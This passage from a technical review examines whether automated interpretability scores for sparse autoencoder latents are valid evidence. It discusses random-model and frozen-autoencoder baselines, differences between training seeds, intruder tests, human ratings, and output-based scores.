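The defence also doesn't cover all the high-scoring latents. In the re-randomised version of Pythia-6.9B with random embeddings, one latent in layer 8 scored 0.979. All five of its top examples contain "receiver" or "transceiver", but the explanation also mentions the year 2009, the words "governor" and "achieved", and other nouns. Another, in layer 12, scored 0.915 with an explanation that lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", along with an attempt at a common theme. The explainer was presumably shown weaker examples with these words. If so,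 the latents respond to several unrelated tokens, and the explanations score higher for listing them. The trained model has a similar latent in layer 0, which scored 0.970 with an explanation that covers words beginning with "inst" and "intim".

In layer 16 of the same random model, a latent scored 0.946 with the explanation "polite expressions of gratitude", although in all its top examples it activates on the letters "cou", as in "couple". Either the latent responds to something quite different at lower activations, or the explanation is wrong and scored highly anyway. In both cases, the score is weak evidence that the latent is monosemantic.

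### Whether a random transformer is a fair comparison

A critic could also say that a random transformer is a poor null model because it still carries the identity of each token. That structure is interpretable, so interpretability scores should be high. On this view, the proper null model is the control, which lacks token identity, and the scores are well above the control's.

Both comparisons are valid, but they test different things. The control shows that the scoring method can't produce good explanations for arbitrary latents. The randomised models show that the method gives good scores to latents that don't depend on the language model's training. The claim that SAEs reveal what a language model has learned needs the second comparison, because latents may score well by reflecting patterns in the input text rather than anything the model learned.

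The scoring method may make the problem worse. The same commenter reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. Fuzzing is especially easy for single-token latents, since the scorer only has to check whether the marked token is the word in the explanation. Negatives that contained the same word in other contexts would make the test harder, but a latent that fires on every occurrence of a word has no such negatives. Harder negatives would therefore lower the scores of some latents from trained models without affecting the simplest latents from random ones.

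### One model family and small samples

All the models in the study belong to the Pythia family, and a single language model wrote and tested the explanations. The samples are also small. The scores of the 16 published latents from the trained Pythia-6.9B have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a margin of error of about 0.03. A comparison at a single layer therefore can't reveal a small advantage for the trained model, and finding no difference doesn't prove there is none.

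Other noise also affects the scores. Chanin audited the measures in the SAEBench suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found two of them unfit for use. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same autoencoder than researchers had assumed. Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing in particular gave unstable scores for individual latents. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds to estimate the uncertainty, but only for Pythia-70M.

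But a consistent advantage for trained models would have shown up as a pattern across many layers and five model sizes, and it didn't. The earlier result from Bricken and colleagues also came from a different model, explainer and kind of score. Noise could hide a small advantage, but it is unlikely to explain why random models scored about as well in two such different studies.

### Board games

The strongest evidence that a transformer's training matters to SAEs comes from small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Karvonen and colleagues studied these in 2024 because a program can work out which piece stands on which square at every move. Researchers can therefore check whether the latents track the state of the board without asking a language model to explain them. Dictionaries from the trained models did clearly better than dictionaries from randomly initialised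 ones.

The difference from the Pythia results makes sense because the text of a game lists moves, and the position on the board depends on all the moves so far. A latent that fires on one move gives little information about the position, so a network has to compute the position, which a random network doesn't do. In ordinary text, a latent can get a high score just by reflecting the words in the input.

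This result favours SAEs, since it shows they can pick up something that only a trained model has. It also weakens the case for relying on automated scores, because the board-game test worked by checking for specific information that isn't explicit in the text. Researchers seldom have known correct answers for ordinary language to check against.

### Consequences for the five premises

The premise that high scores would be unlikely if the model had learned nothing is false for the average fuzzing and detection scores of SAEs trained on Pythia models. Heap and colleagues conclude more cautiously that high average scores "do not, by themselves, guarantee" that an SAE has recovered features the model uses, and they call the usual measures useful but insufficient. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs do find something there.

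The result is less directly relevant to the other premises. Scoring a latent from a random model doesn't show whether the test examples represent everything a latent responds to. The latents whose explanations list unrelated words are further evidence that a high score doesn't show that a latent represents a single concept, but they are a few examples from a small sample. The entropy results add to the doubts about averages over a dictionary, since the latents that distinguish a trained model from a random one may be a minority that barely affects the average. The study doesn't test whether the autoencoder has to learn its own directions.

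In the shuffled one-layer model, dictionary latents can score higher than neurons even though there are no learned features to find. A higher score for latents than for neurons therefore reflects the advantages of a large, sparse dictionary more than how the model represents concepts.

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include randomised models as a baseline and develop measures aimed at abstract latents. The baseline requires modest compute. On a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, the final experiments took about 70 hours for each version of Pythia-6.9B and 10 hours for each version of Pythia-1B. Adding one randomised version would roughly double a study's compute, but would let researchers report how far the trained model's scores exceed the random model's in each layer, instead of the scores alone.

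## Similar scores for autoencoders with random parts

Experiments on random transformers don't show whether the autoencoder has to learn its own directions to get high scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on trained language models by keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values.

### Three restricted autoencoders

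A latent's encoder direction determines when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of the usual autoencoder:

- In the frozen decoder version, the decoder directions never change from their random starting values, but the encoder learns as usual.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder directions never change. Training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold above which each latent fires.
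- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns as usual.

The autoencoders with random parts were trained on two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. Each had a fully trained counterpart that was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The designs included JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

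To score an autoencoder, they picked 200 latents at random from those that fired on at least one token in a million. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each latent from up to 15 of its top activating sequences. It then judged 100 other sequences, of which 50 activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 were random ones that didn't. The score is the share it judged correctly.

### The scores

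The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder had a mean score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one, which is two more mistakes per 100 sequences. The abstract reports the scores as 0.87 and 0.90.

The scores of the strictly frozen versions need separate treatment. Korznikov and colleagues plot their distributions without stating the means, but they do say that roughly 30 per cent of the latents in the frozen encoder BatchTopK autoencoder scored above 0.7. That is enough to set an upper limit. Even if all of those latents scored 1 and all the others scored exactly 0.7, the mean would be

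$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

The true mean is probably well below this. So the frozen encoder version does not match the fully trained autoencoder, and the abstract's claim of a close match can't apply to it.

The table shows the BatchTopK results on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Mean interpretability score | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
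|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | not stated | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | at most 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing tests how well the single best latent identifies a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

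The abstract says that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline did that well on both.

The editing scores also make autoencoders with random parts look closer to trained ones than they are. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama, one JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the trained autoencoder's 0.72.

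### How much a high score tells us

The 30 per cent figure also allows a rough version of the Bayesian calculation. At least two-thirds of the fully trained autoencoder's latents must score above 0.7, because a smaller share could not produce a mean of 0.90 even with perfect scores. A score above 0.7 is therefore between 2.2 and 3.3 times as likely for a latent from the fully trained autoencoder as for one from the frozen encoder version. With even prior odds, a latent scoring above 0.7 has a 69 to 77 per cent probability of coming from the fully trained autoencoder.

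A latent with a high score still has roughly a one in four chance that random numbers determined which direction makes it fire. That is better than the 45 per cent for trained and random transformers, where a high score was no evidence, but it is still weak evidence about any one latent.

The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is much less informative, because each score comes from a single run. Van der Ben and colleagues found that changing only the text corpus moved a mean detection score by more than that. Comparing the two autoencoders on the same data should give a steadier result than comparing across corpora, but one run can't show how much steadier. Korznikov and colleagues report standard deviations for the other measures, and their tables for the second Gemma layer and for Llama don't include interpretability scores.

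### A frozen decoder still has a trained encoder

An automated interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder and the threshold determine. Replacing every decoder direction in a trained autoencoder with a random one would therefore leave every score unchanged, although the reconstructions would be useless.

Freezing the decoder therefore affects the score only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns during training. Nothing restricts the encoder, so an autoencoder with a frozen decoder can still learn to fire on Hebrew text or city names. A high score for this autoencoder would be compatible with random decoder directions, which makes it a good control for the claim that decoder directions match the model's features, but a poor one for the claim that the latents learned what to respond to.

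The autoencoder with a frozen encoder is the right control for that second claim, and its scores are clearly lower. The evidence against the premise is therefore strong for decoder directions but much weaker for encoder directions.

The random directions in the main frozen decoder results also contained some information about the model. Korznikov and colleagues tried drawing them evenly from all directions and from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. They reported the second method for the frozen decoder because it explained more of the variance, 57 per cent for BatchTopK instead of 43 per cent. A vector drawn this way doesn't represent any particular feature, but it is more likely to point where the language model's activations vary most.

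### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

The soft-frozen decoder had the best interpretability score of the restricted versions, so it matters how random it really is. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting value, but it corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Suppose that a latent starts at a random unit vector *r*, and that the model has a feature whose direction *f* is perpendicular to *r*. The latent could move to

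$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This vector has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity with the starting value is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6.

In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 is nearly 30 times that, so no latent would reach it without learning. A dictionary of 73,728 latents also has many starting points. The one closest to a given feature will have a similarity of about 0.09 with it, and from there the latent can reach

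$$0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.09^2} \approx 0.67$$

Korznikov and colleagues defend this control by calculating that the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting points is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is correct, and it means that a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't point exactly along a feature. But every latent can still point partly along one.

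A similarity of 0.6 limits how well a latent can reconstruct a feature, but it matters much less for the interpretability scores, because the encoder is free to detect the feature as accurately as it can. On its own, such a latent can rebuild only 36 per cent of the feature's squared length, and other latents have to supply the rest and cancel the random part. That would explain why the soft-frozen versions reconstruct activations slightly worse than the trained ones.

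Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because of what they saw in ordinary training. A normal JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80 per cent of the variance after 5 per cent of the training steps, compared with 86 per cent at the end. Most decoder directions had moved little by then, and after 10 per cent of the steps their cosine similarity to their starting values was still concentrated near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may be in a "lazy" regime, in which small adjustments to random directions account for most of the performance. But a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a shift of 37 degrees, which could also be seen as a large adjustment that lets an autoencoder learn a lot.

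### Abstract concepts in random directions

Some latents from the restricted versions respond to fairly abstract concepts. Korznikov and colleagues looked at the best-scoring of their 200 latents. In the soft-frozen version, one responds to words expressing kindness and another to expressions about future events and deadlines. One latent from the frozen encoder version responds to the names of sports teams.

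Unlike the random transformers, whose latents mostly responded to one or two tokens, the language model here is trained, so it already places similar text close together in activation space. A latent with a random encoder direction and a high threshold fires only on text far along that direction, and that text may well have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same thing with random directions in BERT. The latent for sports teams is therefore good evidence that Gemma has learned something about sports teams, but not that the autoencoder has.

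Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. This explains the probing results well, because that test searches the whole dictionary for the best latent. It can't explain a high average over 200 latents drawn at random, because a few chance matches in the dictionary would barely affect that average.

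The low scores of random directions in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison don't conflict with this, because those directions had no trained thresholds and were scored by simulation, which is a harder test than detection.

### Artificial data with known features

The true features of Gemma are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, and some features were much more common than others. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was at least 0.8.

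Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained around 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 297 of the 3,200 features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

In a simpler test, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67 per cent of the variance and recovered three features each, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover them, so the other designs failed for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable on this data. They don't expect TopK's advantage to carry over to language models, where its restricted versions also came close to the fully trained one.

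The artificial features occur independently of each other, which real features surely don't. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. They later ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered the features best.

This experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well even when most of its directions are wrong. An autoencoder for a real model could have the same problem, and its interpretability score wouldn't reveal it. The experiment doesn't test automated scores, because its data has no text to explain.

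### Different seeds, different latents

Ordinary training also depends a lot on chance, because the random seed sets an autoencoder's starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired latents across the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

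TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Earlier results had suggested that latents depend less on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design, found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. In their own experiments, ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones, and small dictionaries were more stable than large ones. Bricken and colleagues also used small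 ReLU dictionaries, which could be why they found such similar latents in two one-layer transformers.

The shared latents are evidence against the idea that autoencoders barely move from their starting values. If two latents from different runs learned the same feature but each kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own random start, each would have a similarity of only 0.6 with the feature, and their similarity to each other would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To reach 0.7, each would need a similarity of about 0.84 with the feature, which leaves at most 0.55 with its start. So the 42 per cent of latents that Pythia's two dictionaries share have probably moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit.

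Paulo and Belrose trained on eight billion tokens, 16 times as many as Korznikov and colleagues, and found that longer training increased the share of latents in common. Some of the laziness that Korznikov and colleagues observed may therefore come from measuring early in a fairly short run.

### Whether unshared latents score lower

Paulo and Belrose explained all the latents of two Pythia dictionaries and scored them with a detection test. The average score was 0.72. Latents that appeared in more of the other dictionaries scored higher on average, so the score carries some information about how reproducible a latent is.

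However, many latents found in only one dictionary also scored well. One latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of just 0.10 and responds to short fragments inside longer words. Another latent responds to words such as "the" in legal language and scored 0.91, while its partner responds to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples because the gap in scores was large, so the examples show that such latents exist, but not how common they are.

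Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more thoroughly by training 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a latent with a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent did and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. On average, a latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the autoencoders. This is a higher rate than in the Pythia experiment, but they used a different model and matched latents only by decoder direction.

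Stable latents had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many of them had perfect scores. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent for unstable latents and 32.0 per cent for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from the explanation alone, with 88 per cent accuracy, whether a latent was stable. This suggests that reading the explanations reveals more than the average score does, since a latent that responds to a particular string of letters can score highly without being of much interest.

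Unstable latents also had less effect on the model. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still had a much larger effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions.

Taken together, the unstable latents occupy much the same part of activation space in every run, but each run divides that part up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial features confined to a few dimensions, where autoencoders found the right region but not the individual features. The same thing seems to happen with dense latents. An unstable latent with a high score can therefore have an accurate description and still reflect only one of many possible ways to divide up a real region. Another run would give different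 descriptions, perhaps just as accurate.

Gerasimov and colleagues may have found a practical way to reduce the number of unstable latents. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents.

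### Later work

Korznikov and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions in the later version of their paper. In February 2026 they wrote that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they say that current measures are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The second claim fits the evidence better. If a score barely falls when part of the autoencoder is random, it is a poor test of that part, whatever the fully trained autoencoder has learned.

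The revised version also recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three restricted versions on the same data, evaluate them on every measure they rely on, repeat this with several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each measure instead of a single verdict. Each autoencoder in the study took about 12 hours to train on one Nvidia A100, so the three controls would add roughly 36 hours per design.

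In his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin cites both the results with random parts and the differences between seeds as reasons to think that the usual measures overstate how good SAEs are. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows that better measures are possible, at least for images. It compares trained autoencoders for CLIP, a model that links images with text, with an untrained TopK autoencoder and with random activations. The images, of birds and everyday scenes, have human labels for the concepts they contain. Measures that match latents to these labels were much lower for both controls than for the trained autoencoders. Another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. An untrained autoencoder is easier to distinguish from a trained one than a soft-frozen autoencoder is, so the label-based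 measures would still need testing against partly trained autoencoders.

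## Intruder tests, human raters and causal effects as further evidence

Automated scores barely separate trained transformers from random ones, so the claim that latents are monosemantic needs other kinds of evidence. Other tests examine whether a latent's texts belong together, how human raters judge them, or how the latent changes the model's output. These tests don't depend on how well a written explanation predicts firing. Each supports some of the five premises and is irrelevant to the others.

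### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose designed their intruder test because an explanation score depends on the explainer as well as the latent. A latent may also follow a recognisable pattern that has no short description. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't.

The evaluator sees five 32-token excerpts and has to pick the intruder, the one on which the latent doesn't fire, so guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy. In the other four, marks show where the latent fires. The intruder activates other latents, and about as many of its tokens are marked at random so that the marks don't give it away. A latent's score is the evaluator's accuracy, averaged over the ten activation deciles.

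The researchers judged 105 latents themselves and answered correctly about two-thirds of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. With only 10 to 20 trials per latent, a score of 64 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 24 points, so these scores are much more reliable for the whole group than for any one latent.

Sufficiently strong language models can replace the human evaluators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, and the scores of two people who judged the same 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 per cent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones. People mostly scored the latents higher than Claude did, which suggests Claude wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

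The test supports the premise that scored examples are representative, because it covers every decile and accuracy stayed above chance in the lowest ones. It supports the premise that a latent stands for one concept less well. Suppose a latent fires on legal terms half the time and on cooking verbs the other half, and that the evaluator recognises both topics perfectly. The four activating excerpts all share a topic with probability 1/8, split two and two with probability 3/8, and split three and one with probability 1/2. With a three-and-one split, the intruder and the lone excerpt look equally out of place, and the evaluator has to guess between them. Otherwise, the intruder is the only excerpt without a match. The expected accuracy is

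$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

This is higher than the human average, even though the latent is polysemantic. A latent that responded equally often to ten unrelated topics would score only about 29 per cent. The intruder test is therefore good at detecting latents that respond to many things, but it can miss those that respond to two.

The test also can't detect a latent that misses most occurrences of its concept, because the intruder is a text on some other subject and will seldom contain the concept.

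### Intruder tests on a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* applies the intruder test to a model that predicts protein structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw stretches of protein with marked amino acids instead of marked tokens. A latent passed if Claude found the intruder in at least half of its 40 trials, and 17 of the 141 latents passed. A latent would pass by chance only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

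It is less clear what passing means. The researchers wrote a simple rule that uses only which amino acids are marked. It was right in 36 per cent of trials, slightly more often than Claude (34 per cent), and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. So Claude was mostly recognising latents that prefer a particular amino acid.

In language, the equivalent is a latent that fires on a single word, and random transformers produce many of these. They should be easy to recognise in an intruder test, so the test is unlikely to support the premise that high scores depend on what the model has learned, though neither this study nor Paulo and Belrose's ran it on a randomised model. The protein researchers recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acids, which would force the judge to look at the context.

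A low score can also be the judge's fault. On 20 control cases that each involved a single amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 17 per cent when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97 per cent when the limit was 512. One latent scored 42 per cent and failed, although protein databases confirmed that it tended to fire where proteins bind zinc.

The study provides no evidence about weak activations, because it counted a latent as firing only when its activation reached 60 per cent of its maximum.

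### Blinded human ratings

People can also rate latents directly. Bricken and colleagues found the largest difference in such ratings, between latents and neurons, but their result depends on a single annotator. Later studies used more raters to compare SAE designs.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The latents came from Gated autoencoders and a baseline design. Raters saw them in random order without knowing which autoencoder or layer they came from. They rated Gemma's attention latents separately, though, and so knew which those were.

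Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same procedure, and their five raters found Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally monosemantic. Raters saw examples from each latent's whole activation range and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it was monosemantic. Each design received 135 ratings, so the margin of error on the share of any answer is up to about 8 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a small difference.

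The automated ratings came from a simulation test in which Gemini Flash both explained the latents and predicted their activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher than Gated ones on average, which is compatible with the human ratings. But Gemini predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so an explanation that fitted only those texts could still score well.

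The simulation test included a control, a JumpReLU autoencoder whose weights were all random. Its latents scored much worse than those of trained autoencoders, although their average was clearly above zero. This supports the premise that high scores require the autoencoder to learn its own directions, at least when the alternative is an autoencoder that has learned nothing. The human raters didn't see any of the control's latents, so its automated scores can't be compared with human judgement.

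Human ratings mainly support the premises that the examples are representative and that a latent stands for one concept, because raters saw weak activations and could reject a latent that responded to unrelated things. They provide little evidence about whether a latent misses occurrences of its concept, because raters judged it from text that activates it. The main human evidence that scores depend on what the model has learned is that Bricken and colleagues' annotator gave lower ratings to a model with shuffled weights, but the rating scheme favoured the trained model.

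### Agreement between people and automated scores

Paulo and Belrose compared their human intruder scores with automated scores for the same latents. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection, so fuzzing accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in the human scores and detection for about 23 per cent. Noise in the human scores lowers both correlations, so it can't explain the gap. On 50 latents from Gemma 2 9B, intruder scores from a language model also agreed better with fuzzing (0.83) than with detection (0.67).

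The intruder test and fuzzing both show the evaluator which tokens are marked, while detection doesn't. This probably explains part of the difference.

The result makes it harder to choose a score, because van der Ben and colleagues found that detection scores were much more repeatable than fuzzing scores. Paulo and Belrose evaluated each latent on 100 prompts, which may have made their fuzzing scores less noisy. A study that can use only one score has to choose between agreement with people and repeatability.

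### Logit weights, ablation and pinning

All the evidence so far concerns the text that activates a latent. Bricken and colleagues also studied, in three ways, how their latents affect the output of the one-layer transformer.

**Logit weights.** A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the logits is approximately

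$$\ell_i = d_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $W_{\text{down}}$ contains the output weights of the MLP, $\pi L$ approximates the rescaling step before the output, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ converts the result into one number per token. For the Arabic latent, most tokens had weights near zero. A small separate group, mainly Arabic characters and the fragments the tokenizer uses to build them, had much higher weights.

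Logit weights can overstate a latent's effect. The weights might be too small to matter, the latent might fire only when other latents have already made those tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of the rescaling step might be poor.

To check this, the researchers ablated the latent by subtracting its contribution at the MLP throughout the text, then running the rest of the model as usual. In one example, this made every token in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. It makes sense that the latent lowers the full stop's probability, because other scripts use it too.

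The researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue by counting. They then pinned a latent at the highest value they had observed, and the model wrote text that matched their interpretation of the latent.

These results can't come from patterns in the data alone. Such patterns can shape the latents through the MLP's activations, but the autoencoder's training doesn't use the weights between the MLP and the output.

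The shuffled model supports this, because Claude did no better than chance at telling which tokens that model's latents promote. This is the best evidence that the results depend on what the language model has learned. But it concerns the match between a latent's inputs and its outputs, so it doesn't restore confidence in scores that measure only when a latent fires.

Logit weights could also test whether the autoencoder has learned its directions, because a decoder direction that stayed random should promote random tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test also uses the decoder, and it distinguished the trained autoencoder from the one with a frozen decoder but not from the one with a soft-frozen decoder.

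Causal evidence is also limited, because effects in a one-layer model may not carry over to deeper ones. Researchers also learn little from causal tests about the occurrences a latent misses unless they look for another latent that fires there. For example, the Arabic latent failed to fire on five examples of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

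### Scoring explanations by their effect on the output

A good explanation of what activates a latent might be a poor guide to how the latent affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues found that changing neurons with highly rated explanations usually affected the output no more than changing random ones. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) later developed a score for how well an explanation describes a latent's effect on the output.

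They gave the language model open-ended prompts such as "I think" and let it write up to 25 tokens while they held one latent at a high value. Three prompts at four strengths gave 12 texts. They did the same with two other randomly chosen latents. GPT-4o mini read the first latent's explanation and all three sets of texts, then chose the set that matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

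For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, explanations written from activating text led to the right choice 49 per cent of the time. The figure was 56.5 per cent for explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote from the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest, and 55 per cent for explanations written from the tokens whose logits changed most when the latent was amplified.

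Suppose that each explanation either always leads to the right choice or doesn't help at all. If a share *p* of the explanations help, the expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. An accuracy of 49 per cent means that *p* is about 24 per cent, and 56.5 per cent means about 35 per cent. So most explanations are little help in predicting what the model writes when a latent is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the score is fairly noisy, and holding a latent at a high value can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Some of the failures will therefore come from the test rather than from the explanations.

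Explanations from activating text were still better at predicting what activates a latent, and combining both sources generally gave the best results on both tests. To see how the two kinds of explanation differ, the researchers compared them for 100 latents:

- They were similar for 41 latents.
- For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together. An example from elsewhere in the paper is a latent that fires on competitive business text and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".
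- For 23, the output explanation was a broader version of the input one.
- For 13, there was no clear relation.

A latent for "trade war" might still be monosemantic even if its effect on the output doesn't match that label. But a score based only on activating text can't show that the latent affects the output as its label suggests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervening in the model. If that holds generally, choosing latents by their input-based scores would be a poor way to find ones for controlling a model.

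The same methods are also relevant to whether the sampled latents are representative of the dictionary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that a public database listed as dead and used each latent's output tokens to write up to 1,600 prompts for it. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of these latents activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9 per cent in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one other token, so these activations may be weak evidence of how the latents behave on ordinary text. Even so, studies that exclude latents as dead may be excluding some that can activate.

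### Scores without language-model explanations

Several recent measures are meant to quantify monosemanticity without using written explanations of latents. Most come from work on image models, where human labels are easier to find.

For language, Paulo and Belrose proposed example embedding scoring. A small embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the score reflects whether a new activating text lies closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. The score's correlation with human intruder scores was 0.42 before they fine-tuned the embedding model and 0.78 afterward. They fine-tuned it on latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the measure isn't fully independent of explanations.

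The MonoSemanticity score (MS) uses a similar idea for images. An image model embeds the images that activate a latent, and the score is their average similarity, weighted toward the images that activate it most strongly. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the score depends on the embedding model. Two random images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, another image model. Using CLIP therefore raises the scores even if the latents are no more coherent.

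Their alternative uses the autoencoder's own latents to measure similarity. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents that are active on image *n*, where a latent counts as active if it exceeds its mean activation in the training data. The score of latent *k* is the average overlap between pairs of images that activate it:

$$s_k = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}\right]$$

A latent for birds' wings should score well because images with wings also tend to activate latents for beaks and feathers. A latent that fired on islands and musical instruments scored 0.12, and one that fired on animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05. MS ranked these two latents in the opposite order.

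The score is a weak basis for comparing autoencoders because the lowest possible overlap between images depends on how many latents are active. Any two images that activate latent *k* share at least that latent, so the minimum is 1/19 (about 0.053) if each image has 10 active latents and 1/127 (about 0.008) if each has 64. This may explain part of why Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for sparser TopK autoencoders. They also found that removing the latents most relevant to an image class reduced accuracy on that class more in autoencoders with higher average scores. Sparsity could affect both the scores and the loss of accuracy.

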